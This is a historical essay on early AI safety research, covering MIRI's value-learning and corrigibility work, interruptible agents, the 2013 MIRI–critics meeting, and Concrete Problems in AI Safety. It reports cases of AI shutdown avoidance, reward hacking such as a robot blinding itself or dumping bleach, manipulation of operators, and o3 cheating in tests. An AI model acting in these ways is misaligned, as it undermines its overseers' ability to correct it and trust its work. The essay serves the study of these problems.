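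*Corrigibility* assumes almost nothing about learning. The agent already has its utility function and its probabilities, and the analysis doesn't depend on how it got them. This makes the problem hard to avoid by changing the agent's architecture, but it also means that writing the paper required no knowledge of deep learning.

### Learning values from labelled examples

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses ordinary machine learning more than the other papers in this group. Soares pointed out that nobody can write down rules for recognising a cat in a video, but people can train a system to do it. He suggested that they might train a machine to recognise good outcomes in the same way. The system he imagined builds a causal model of the world, rates the outcomes it could bring about, and adjusts the ratings in response to labelled examples. He rejected the simpler option of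 giving the system rewards, because he expected a sufficiently intelligent system to wirehead.

Training on labelled examples brings back the problem that Yudkowsky had raised against Hibbard. Soares imagined a training set in which real happy people have high ratings and real suffering has low ones. The simplest pattern that fits this data rates human-shaped things highly if they say they are happy, so the system might fill the world with cheap animatronic puppets. The trainers could easily forget to include a puppet with a low rating, because the rating seems too obvious to mention. By then Hibbard had conceded the flaw in his 2001 proposal.

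Yudkowsky had used the argument against a proposal, and Soares turned it into a research problem. He wanted a system that notices when its examples are ambiguous and asks its operators to clarify. The hard part is deciding what to ask. The puppets differ from people in having no brains, but a system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and its operators might lose interest long before it asked about brains. Soares suggested studying how humans learn concepts from very few examples.

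His second difficulty was that a system's model of the world can change. Suppose programmers train a machine to make diamond, using examples labelled by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. The machine later adopts a better model of physics, based on protons, neutrons and electrons. If the code that identifies carbon atoms finds none in the new model, the machine rates nearly all outcomes as equally worthless. It then acts on the tiny chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

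Soares also considered having the machine use a model of its operators to work out what they want. He thought inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, might be a good start. But such a machine could score well by changing its operators to make them easier to please. He noted that forbidding it to influence them would not work, since every question it asks influences them a little.

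Soares did not train anything either. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave MIRI's reasons for preferring theory. They called value learning vital, but four of their six topics concerned how to describe a reliable reasoner. They looked for problems that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and thought most of the work of making a real superhuman system safe could hardly begin without a working design for one. They compared their work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess play, which no computer could carry out but which explained what a practical chess program was approximating.

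This is a reasonable defence of the work on idealised reasoners. It is less convincing for the work on ambiguous training data, because researchers in 2015 could have trained an image classifier on deliberately misleading pictures and tested ways to make it request human help. Machine learning researchers already studied this problem in active learning, where a system keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples and requests labels where the hypotheses disagree. Soares's 2015 report cites none of that work.

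### Interruptible learners and MIRI's 2016 agenda

Two papers from 2016 brought these ideas closer to the algorithms engineers used. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked whether a reinforcement learner would learn to avoid being interrupted, for instance by disabling a red button, and found that this depends on how it learns.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short cut or a longer road worth 7. At the end of the short cut, carrying on is worth 10, but half the time an operator stops the robot there, which is worth 0. The Q-learning method values the short cut by the best action available there, so its estimate stays at 10 however often the operator steps in. Sarsa, another common method, uses the action that actually followed, so its estimate falls towards 5 and the robot learns to take the longer road, where nobody stops it.

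Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safe in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safe too. They extended the result to ideal agents that no computer could run. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) welcomed this as a new approach to corrigibility. The work was relevant to a method then in use, since DeepMind's Atari program used a deep-network version of Q-learning, but a proof about the basic algorithm does not automatically cover a deep network. The approach also shares a fault with utility indifference, because a robot that ignores interruptions when it learns has no particular reason to keep its stop button working.

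In spring 2016, Jessica Taylor came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. MIRI itself turned to machine learning that July with *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a report by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues. The report's eight topics include training a system to imitate people on difficult tasks, helping an overseer judge what a system has done, limiting side effects, and getting a system to stop once it has done well enough. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) grouped the first three of these as ways of making systems safer by giving them less autonomy.

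In the section on ambiguous examples, Taylor and colleagues took up Soares's problem and supplied what his report had left out. They cited research on active learning going back to 1992. They noted that neural networks are notoriously overconfident, and discussed a recent finding that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, can be used to estimate how uncertain the network is. They explained that existing methods fell short because most assume that new cases resemble the training data, and because being right 95% of the time is not enough where a single error could be disastrous.

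Like Soares, they illustrated the problem with the tank legend, but their network had to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. They added a better example in a footnote, from the machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich. He told them that a classifier in his laboratory had learned to identify insects on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because people had prepared the slides for different species on different days.

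According to *MIRI update and fundraising case*, the agenda was designed for a world in which AGI might come soon and would rest on methods not much more principled than modern deep learning. In August 2016 MIRI planned to begin work on it alongside its older research. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff had come to think early AGI was more likely. This should have made the agenda more relevant, but MIRI set it aside, and Taylor stopped working on its problems. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), the institute said it would continue its agent foundations research and try out new ideas in working code. It wanted to hire software engineers for the coding work, preferably with machine learning experience.

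## Arguments between AI risk thinkers and AI researchers, 2011 to 2015

Alexander Kruel, the LessWrong member who questioned Legg in 2011, sent much the same email to every AI researcher of any reputation he could find. In the first months most did not reply, and a few replied but asked him not to publish their answers. According to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, he had interviewed 37 people by about the end of 2012. They included machine learning researchers such as Michael Littman, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the statistician Larry Wasserman, along with the mathematician Timothy Gowers and several people with their own AGI projects.

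Kruel asked by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked how likely such an AI was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. The later version in *Interview series on risks from AI* adds a question about how important it is to study the risks before building a machine that can radically modify itself.

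Twenty people gave all three dates, and their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070, but individual answers varied widely. Richard Loosemore, who worked on AGI, gave even odds by 2020, while Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, gave them by 2200. Most respondents seem to have found extinction implausible. Pat Hayes, a veteran of logic-based AI, said the chance was zero and the idea ludicrous. Michael Dyer was certain that machines would come to dominate people, and thought human survival would then be up to the machines. Researchers who did not reply to Kruel may have found extinction even less plausible than those who did.

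Littman had worked in AI for almost 25 years, mainly on reinforcement learning. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI* he gave 2050, 2062 and 2112 as his dates and "epsilon", meaning practically zero, as the chance of extinction. Whenever he demonstrated a learning robot, someone asked if it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and that ended any useful discussion. He thought a mind can't become much more intelligent by introspection, because it has to test its ideas in the world. He therefore gave a human-level AI only a 1% chance of becoming superhuman within five years.

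A reader replied that a dangerous machine wouldn't need to talk or resemble a human mind, only to be good at physics and engineering. The reader added that some engineering problems are limited by computing power. This reply assumes that a machine could make a lot of progress in these fields without experiments, which Littman doubted. But Littman's argument is about how quickly a machine could become superhuman, and one that took twenty years could still be dangerous.

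Littman did not change his mind. An article noted in Polhemus's *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (2015) quoted him calling dread predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic". Two years later, he saw no value in work on long-term AI risk, according to jefftk's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017). He was still reassuring people in Amii's *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), arguing that people, not programs, are in charge.

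Schmidhuber was much closer to Yudkowsky's view of self-improvement. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* he said there was a high chance that, in the next few decades, an AI would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, mostly because of his own work. He meant his work on the Gödel machine rather than his neural networks. The Gödel machine is a program that searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites part of itself once it has proved that the change is useful. It can start from a method of Hutter's that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the best algorithm whose speed can be proved, plus a constant delay. If the delay were $10^{30}$ steps, a computer running three trillion steps a second would take about ten billion years to finish it. Schmidhuber admitted that the delay mattered for real problems, but thought practical versions might come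 soon.

He also thought it hopeless to ensure that all AIs would be provably friendly. He argued that once somebody publishes a recipe for a self-improving machine, many users will give the machine goals of their own, and the winners will decide which values count as good. This objection is stronger than most in the series because he accepted that such machines are possible and denied only that MIRI's remedy would work. One reader was shocked that he did not conclude that nobody should publish the recipe.

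Some of the readers knew machine learning well. One pointed out that a program that compresses photographs of Manhattan very well must contain a good statistical model of how Manhattan looks, so feeding random bits into its decompressor should produce new pictures of the city. The reader proposed generating pictures that could fool people as a milestone, but thought it "impossibly distant". Neural networks were producing convincing pictures about ten years later. Another reader warned Kruel that emails from a layman might put influential researchers off the subject before Bostrom's book came out.

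### MIRI and three critics, October 2013

The fullest record of an argument from these years is the 62-page transcript of a meeting on 27 October 2013. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three people who cared about AI risk but doubted MIRI's approach: Holden Karnofsky, co-head of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI published the transcript with a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the summary, but Yudkowsky thought it expressed his views poorly and wrote his side himself.

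Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with the problem, so MIRI would. He thought safety had to be part of an AGI's design from the beginning, so he had little hope of giving useful results to somebody else's nearly finished project in thirty years. Steinhardt saw this as a matter of degree, since the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add it. He also doubted that mathematicians, whom MIRI was recruiting, had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed a large academic field, like string theory. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt and others who worked on AI.

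Muehlhauser's opening remarks are important evidence on the neglect charge because they show that MIRI's director did not dismiss machine learning. In MIRI's transcript, he says that the fastest route to AGI is probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". MIRI was working on something else because he thought a safe system would need a very different architecture, as autopilot software does. This was a risky bet because MIRI's results might not apply to the kluge.

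Yudkowsky was less well informed about the field. A year after a neural network won an image recognition contest in 2012, he said that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then said that admirers of the old networks had seemed to enjoy not understanding them, whereas he thought deep belief networks had better theory and layers that people could inspect. Steinhardt agreed that researchers now liked theory and transparency. But the 2012 winner was trained by ordinary backpropagation and was not a deep belief network, and most of its successors have been just as opaque.

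Steinhardt also described programs that watch an expert drive and infer the driver's goals, such as staying on smooth road and avoiding slippery patches. Yudkowsky had not heard of this work. He asked good questions and learned that the researchers had classified the types of road in advance, so the program didn't have to form the concept of slipperiness itself. But the method was inverse reinforcement learning, on which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had published in 2000, and it was probably the closest thing in machine learning to MIRI's own problem of teaching a machine what to value. MIRI had caught up by 2015, and Soares was recommending the method as a starting point.

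### Would testing be enough?

Amodei asked about a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, built with opaque statistical methods. He thought Google might build one within 10 or 20 years. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put such a system into a Friendly AI, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the system only learned about the world. He was more nervous about systems that learn what to *do*, especially if they can modify themselves. He thought the machine learning of the day was mostly fine, but would worry far more about the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

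Steinhardt asked why Yudkowsky distrusted statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky replied, much as he had in *Magical Categories*, that such guarantees cover only cases like the ones tested, and that a superintelligence would be in circumstances that no test had sampled. He reused his example of smiling faces, this time with an AI that passes 10,000 tests while it is weak.

Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He pointed out that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei added that even making people smile would take a detailed understanding of them. Yudkowsky replied, as he had to Hibbard, that the AI had understood the difference all along and the programmers had misunderstood the AI.

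He then made what was probably his best argument of the day, that nothing corrects an AI's wrong goals the way reality corrects its false beliefs. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon make bad predictions and can correct itself, because "reality bites back". But if an error changes a tenth of what an AI values, the other nine tenths give it no reason to notice, and all its predictions may still come true. Steinhardt answered that an AI has to predict people, so what they really want will be one of perhaps a thousand concepts it has about them. But he accepted that nothing would connect this concept to the AI's actions. He had already called the problem of specifying goals "pretty real", and expected people to have strong incentives to solve it before AI became superhuman.

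Trained models have since provided some evidence for both views. Language models have learned a great deal about what people want, as Steinhardt expected. But o3 cheated in METR's tests even though it could tell that the user would not want this.

### Could an AI only answer questions?

Karnofsky had earlier suggested that AI might develop as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. He offered this as a possibility MIRI had neglected, not as a finished design. He agreed that people would eventually have to solve the hard philosophical problems, but wanted to wait until they had better AI to help them and to experiment on. Yudkowsky feared that waiting that long might leave no time to solve them.

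Amodei noted that Google Maps remembers very little and can easily work out the route again after a mile, and suggested that regularly wiping an AI's memory might give it less scope to manipulate people. Yudkowsky imagined asking such an AI to design a Boeing 747. He argued that if it lost its memory after designing the wing and then designed the rest of the aircraft to fit, whatever had caused it to manipulate people the first time would do so again.

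Steinhardt preferred to discuss an "oracle" that turned a question in English into logic and probabilities and found the answer in a large database. Yudkowsky objected that a machine without any goals, though perhaps possible, would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI, because he expected programmers to need help from an AI that had goals. This surprised Amodei, who had assumed that Yudkowsky considered the idea unsafe or incoherent.

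Yudkowsky worried more about a machine that makes plans. If asked for a way to cure malaria, it might design a protein factory that contains the beginnings of a second AI, labelled as something like a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought people could catch this by having the machine predict the future with and without that component. Yudkowsky agreed that this might work, unless someone had limited the machine's predictions to a year ahead to try to make it safer. He compared fixing such problems one at a time to playing whack-a-mole with a hundred moles.

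Amodei thought the central disagreement was over how hard it would be to see what an AI was doing. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. But in his experience, researchers first found something that worked and only then tried to understand it. He recalled suggesting an example to Bostrom for a chapter on machine ethics, in which a bank's neural network rejects black applicants without being given their race, because it uses something correlated with race. He said something like this had since happened.

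Steinhardt and Amodei were right that an oracle was plausible. Within ten years language models could answer questions in fluent English, and developers had built them without needing a Friendly AI or a goal-directed one. But companies soon gave these models tools and had them carry out long tasks, so the separation between answering and acting that had made the oracle attractive did not last.

### Academics and the shutdown button

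Yudkowsky complained that people who proposed ways to make AI safe never asked, as a computer security expert would, how their schemes could fail. Karnofsky replied that people say stupid things about any subject before it becomes a proper field. Steinhardt suspected Yudkowsky of judging others by whether they agreed with what he found obvious. Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also discovered a misunderstanding about the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty that agents have in trusting their own proofs, which MIRI had been working on. Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt several times that it wasn't a big obstacle to AI. Steinhardt took this to mean that it was a small one, but Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on.

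Amodei thought MIRI should describe its problems in plain English and let academics formalise them. Yudkowsky thought he would have to do most of the work before anyone else would join in. He then posed the shutdown button problem to Steinhardt, which he and his colleagues later took up in *Corrigibility*. Steinhardt thought known techniques might already solve it, since any program can be made to run as usual but halt soon after it reads a 1 from a particular input. Yudkowsky objected that this describes the machine the AI is running on, and that an AI with a task to finish would build itself another machine or put a hand in front of the button.

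It took a long argument, but Steinhardt came to understand the harder problem from a description in English, which gives Amodei's view some support. However, Steinhardt thought other problems had to come first.

Karnofsky had not changed his mind by the following January, when he told Yudkowsky in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* that they "do not see eye to eye on AI", though he was open to putting some resources into the problem. In 2016 he wrote publicly that he had come to take AI risk much more seriously.

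### Steinhardt on cultural distance

Steinhardt met Muehlhauser again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI published a record of that conversation too. Muehlhauser thought MIRI's difficulty with researchers was mostly due to inferential distance, LessWrong's term for the number of steps in an argument that a listener has yet to take. Researchers would tell him that human-level AI was 300 years away, then admit that they had never considered even basic evidence about it. Steinhardt thought it was reasonable that they hadn't, because their daily work would be the same whether human-level AI was 20 or 100 years away.

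He thought cultural distance was a bigger problem. One of the first things he had seen on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and he disagreed with it. He found much of Yudkowsky's writing unclear, and better at evangelising than at persuading sceptics. Yet he considered AI safety very important, so researchers evidently didn't need to accept all of MIRI's unusual views before they would take safety seriously. In MIRI's paraphrase, he recommended starting from the fact that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and that badly engineered ones cause harm. Researchers could then work on a continuous range of problems, from those in existing systems to those in much more complex ones.

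Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He said that some people disliked the approach because it might lead researchers into work of almost no value. He also doubted that the scale was continuous, since engineers can test a self-driving car, switch it off and adjust it, but may not be able to do the same with a machine that improves itself. This is a serious objection, and a version of Yudkowsky's point about testing. Steinhardt's approach was better at attracting researchers, though. He and Amodei took a similar approach in a 2016 paper that many machine learning researchers read.

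### The quarrel over *Superintelligence*

Stephen Hawking warned about AI in the spring of 2014, Bostrom's book came out that summer, and in October Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon. Many researchers were annoyed. In 2015 Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars.

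Ng's comparison is best read as a claim that nobody can do useful work on a problem so far off. Legg and Karnofsky had made more careful versions of the same point. But settlers on Mars would have decades to notice that it was filling up. The AI risk thinkers were worried about a problem that might arrive with little warning and take decades to solve, so how far off it was mattered less than whether a solution would be ready in time. The date was also much less certain than Ng's joke suggested, since half the people who had given Kruel a full set of dates saw at least a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2035.

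Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, also played down the danger and remarked that most of the people worrying about an AI that reprograms itself were not AI researchers. That was true of Hawking and Musk but not of Legg or Russell. LeCun's more substantial argument, which he published with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, is that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so machines won't have it unless somebody builds it in. This is a good reply to fears of a scenario like the one in *Terminator*, but it doesn't rebut Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources, which doesn't depend on an urge to dominate.

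Members of Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal argued about AI risk among themselves, according to David Krueger, who had gone there in 2013 to study deep learning. When he told some fellow students over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy, and few seemed to have thought about the question. After *Superintelligence* appeared, Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down the concerns, and he sent the interview to the group's mailing list with an article criticising the 2015 open letter on AI research priorities.

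Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He quoted a passage on self-protection from the research priorities document that accompanied the letter. The passage repeated Omohundro's argument, which Krueger was now putting to one of the world's leading deep learning groups. He also recommended Kruel's interviews, where he had recognised the names of Wasserman, Littman, Schmidhuber and Legg. The thread had 66 replies, 21 by Krueger and 11 by Bengio.

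The argument Krueger remembers best from those weeks is Bengio's remark that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. The remark shows that size alone doesn't produce intelligence, but Bostrom's case didn't depend on size alone, and a machine's designers can also change its learning methods and training. Krueger thought the arguments against him were poor, but he is recalling a long dispute from one side, and Bengio may have made better ones. Knowing machine learning didn't guarantee that someone would be listened to, either. Krueger recalls that people around him dismissed Russell as a researcher from the era before learning systems.

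Bengio's view softened fairly quickly. By about 2016, according to Krueger, he considered the concern valid and was glad that a few people were working on it, but thought other problems were more pressing. His views changed more after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which he has said convinced him that human-level AI could be much closer than he had assumed. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* he discussed why reading more about the subject had made him more worried, and why losing control of AI would matter even if humanity survived it. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a "Scientist AI" to explain evidence and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, much like the oracle that Steinhardt and Amodei had defended in 2013.

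## Machine learning researchers who took up the concern, 2012 to 2015

David Krueger, who argued with Yoshua Bengio's group about *Superintelligence*, was worried about AI before he studied it. He had read arguments online that AI might replace humanity and thought they were pretty good, but he expected human-level AI to take about a century. He saw machine learning as glorified statistics. In 2009 he heard a five-minute lecture on neural networks, which concluded, as was usual then, that they didn't work.

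In late 2012 Krueger took Geoffrey Hinton's free online course. Hinton's team had just won the image recognition contest, and he also showed a network that wrote rambling text one character at a time and invented plausible words. In one afternoon Krueger's estimate of the time until advanced AI fell from a century to a couple of decades. The next year he joined the Montreal group. Most of its members had not thought about the risk, though he had wondered whether they had good reasons not to worry or were looking forward to being replaced.

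Krueger believes he was the second person to enter AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. He thought he was the first until he learned that Owain Evans, who had once supervised him as an intern, had done so a couple of years earlier. The ranking is doubtful, because Krueger can only count people he has heard of, and because it depends on how much the risk must have motivated someone for them to count. Legg, for example, had begun his PhD in 2003 because he expected human-level AI, though not mainly because he feared it. But if Krueger is even roughly right, very few people had entered AI largely because of extinction risk by 2013.

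### From AI risk to machine learning

Jan Leike became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012, while working on software verification as a master's student. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said he chose to do his PhD with Hutter on AIXI because nobody knew what AGI would look like and he wanted to work on something general. One of his results was that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on the choice of programming language, as does Legg's measure of intelligence.

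DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper and then AlphaGo convinced Leike that deep reinforcement learning was promising. His mathematical tools didn't help much there. Theorists can say how long a reinforcement learner will take to learn if it keeps a separate estimate for every situation, but once it has to generalise between situations, the simplest methods fail even on some examples with two states. So he turned to experiments and joined DeepMind after six months at FHI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He later thought he had spent too long on details that mattered for publishing papers on AIXI but were of little use for understanding real systems. Leike took learning agents seriously well before 2016, but until then he studied idealised ones.

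Victoria Krakovna was doing a PhD between statistics and machine learning when she got involved in the rationality community around LessWrong and became convinced that AI safety mattered. In 2014 she co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies. In the institute's profile *Victoria Krakovna*, she said that meeting AI researchers at its events moved her thesis towards machine learning, and she studied how to interpret what learning systems do. She then joined DeepMind's safety team.

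### Steinhardt and Amodei

Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei are harder to classify because they disagreed with MIRI but already shared its concern. They represented the machine learning view at their October 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky, and Steinhardt thought logical approaches were unlikely to reach human-level AI. But MIRI introduced them as members of the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good and overlapped heavily with LessWrong.

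In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (June 2015), Steinhardt argued firmly to other researchers that AI deserves the care that engineers give to bridges, because trained systems are opaque, hard to divide into parts and fragile. He cited a program that labelled names in text with 92% accuracy on one collection but only 58% on another that looked much the same. He thought few machine learning researchers would dispute the need for such care, yet hardly any were working on it. He also asked whether AI needs more care than bridges do.

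He tentatively answered yes to the second question. He listed several ways that AI could do global harm, including cyber-attacks, sudden mass unemployment and a powerful system that pursues too narrow a goal. He thought each was unlikely, but that the total risk might be large.

Steinhardt also made Yudkowsky's 2013 point that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. Using a machine learning term, he called learning values a "weakly supervised" task, meaning that the training data gives only indirect evidence of the right answer. He still rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis. The people he thanked for comments included Muehlhauser and Soares of MIRI and Percy Liang, a machine learning professor at Stanford.

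Amodei came from physics. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had studied the brain because he wanted to understand intelligence. By the end of his short postdoc, he said, AI had begun to work, and he thought he could learn more about intelligence by building parts of it. He went to the Chinese company Baidu, where he helped lead work on speech recognition with deep networks, and then to Google. If Legg is right that he and Amodei had been discussing AGI safety since about 2005, Amodei was concerned about it years before he worked in machine learning.

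By 2015, Open Philanthropy, a major grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, was getting advice on AI risk from people who trained learning systems. That year it named Amodei, then at Baidu, and Steinhardt as scientific advisers with whom it had discussed the future of AI. Amodei disagreed with MIRI about how likely an AGI was to destroy humanity. He told Wiblin that this could happen in principle but that he did not think it was the default outcome, and he compared his safety work to installing a fire alarm.

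### Senior academics with reservations

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had raised the subject earlier than any of these younger researchers except perhaps Amodei. As president of the main American AI society, he set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. Horvitz and Selman reported in August 2009 that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. They still recommended more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems. In 2014 Horvitz endowed a hundred-year study at Stanford of AI's effects, but in January 2015 he told the BBC that he fundamentally didn't think people would lose control of AI.

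Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, discussed the risks with Open Philanthropy in 2014. In his short essay *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), he complained that people wrote as if researchers were piling up some kind of "Smartonium" that would explode once enough of it was in one place. He thought an explosion would require a very specific kind of system, one that could design new machines and then give them autonomy and resources. His objection is useful because it identifies the step that people would need to control.

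These three made it more respectable to discuss the subject, but they should not be counted as converts to Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's view. David McAllester, a machine learning theorist in Chicago, came much closer to it. According to a newspaper report, he considered it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous". Slate Star Codex quoted the report in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list published in May 2015 to show that experts did worry.

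### The founding of OpenAI

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he added, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

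That December Altman, Elon Musk and several researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people who built the 2012 image recognition network. Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote in the announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". In an interview published the same day, Musk said the best defence against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it.

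Musk's remedy of spreading AI more widely would address the danger of a tyrant monopolising it, but not the danger of a machine that nobody can control, which it could make worse. Amodei, who joined OpenAI in July 2016, told Wiblin it was a misconception that OpenAI meant to hand everyone an AGI without safety precautions. He understood the aim as sharing the benefits once people had solved the problem of control. By July 2017 the founders, motivated by their fears, had built a strong deep learning laboratory with about 55 staff, but its safety team consisted of only Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start.

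### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016 several of these people published a list of safety problems that researchers could study with existing systems (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Amodei and Chris Olah were at Google, and their four co-authors included Steinhardt, Christiano and John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI.

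| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the earlier work was |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because going round it is slower | Little anywhere; some by AI risk thinkers |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Mostly by AI risk thinkers |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can't ask about every object | Both groups |
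| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Machine learning |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | Mostly machine learning |

Stuart Armstrong had discussed a version of the side effects problem online in 2012. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes three steps and breaks a vase, for a score of 7, while the route around the vase takes five steps, for a score of 5. A penalty of 4 for any change to the room other than the delivery cuts the first score to 3, so the robot goes around. But the robot now also has a reason to stop a colleague from moving a chair, since that change would be penalised too. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising only the difference from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though they noted that doing nothing isn't always safe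 for a robot carrying something heavy.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, citing Ring and Orseau, Hibbard, Dewey, and Everitt and Hutter. It also described more ordinary ways for a reward to go wrong. A designer who notices that cleaner offices use more bleach might reward a cleaning robot for using bleach, and the robot could then pour the bleach down the drain. The paper proposed putting Ring and Orseau's delusion box into realistic simulations and looking for learning methods that resist it. The idea had existed only as mathematics for five years, and this experiment would test it on trained systems.

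Oversight is a problem because a person can't inspect everything a system does. Amodei and colleagues, drawing on an essay by Christiano, proposed training agents that receive their true reward signal only occasionally. For example, a program might learn an Atari game from a few direct reports of its score, and learn that the number on the screen usually matches the true score. Exploration already had a large technical literature. Yudkowsky had described distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike its training, in his smiling faces example, but the methods Amodei and colleagues reviewed came from machine learning, statistics and econometrics. Some of the group had seen the problem in speech recognisers, which failed on noisy recordings while remaining highly confident.

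The paper reported no experiments, but it gave machine learning researchers problems they could recognise and start on without accepting any claims about superintelligence. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, however, recalled researchers at White House meetings that summer insisting that talks cover only short-term issues.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level", and that MIRI, FHI and similar groups had not focused much on modern machine learning. This supports part of the charge that AI risk thinkers neglected machine learning, and it comes from people who knew their work well and had built on it. But AI risk thinkers had also contributed many of the ideas in the Amodei paper, and some had co-written it. Amodei and colleagues named informal writings by Steinhardt and Christiano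 as an inspiration, and thanked Legg, Orseau, Krueger and Krakovna for detailed comments.

Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he described most earlier discussion as very hypothetical and speculative. He had published work on the inner workings of neural networks by 2015, but that isn't evidence that he was then worried about losing control of AI, so he should not be counted among the people concerned before 2016. In early 2021, he and Amodei were among seven people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) that they wanted to use present-day models to study future risks.

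### How many there were

Krueger, Evans, Leike, Krakovna, Steinhardt and Amodei all did research on learning systems or agents and were concerned about AI risk before 2016. Adding Legg, Russell, Christiano and McAllester to these six makes ten, and including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich, who had reservations, makes thirteen. A stricter count, limited to people already working with deep networks, would clearly include only Krueger, Amodei and Legg.

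The true number was certainly higher. Legg knew AGI researchers who kept quiet to protect their reputations, and others may have had no reason to write about their views. Memory could also have inflated the count, since Krueger, Leike and Krakovna described their early concern after it had become something to be proud of. A reasonable guess is that between 20 and 50 machine learning researchers took loss of control seriously by the end of 2015, but a looser definition could easily double that.

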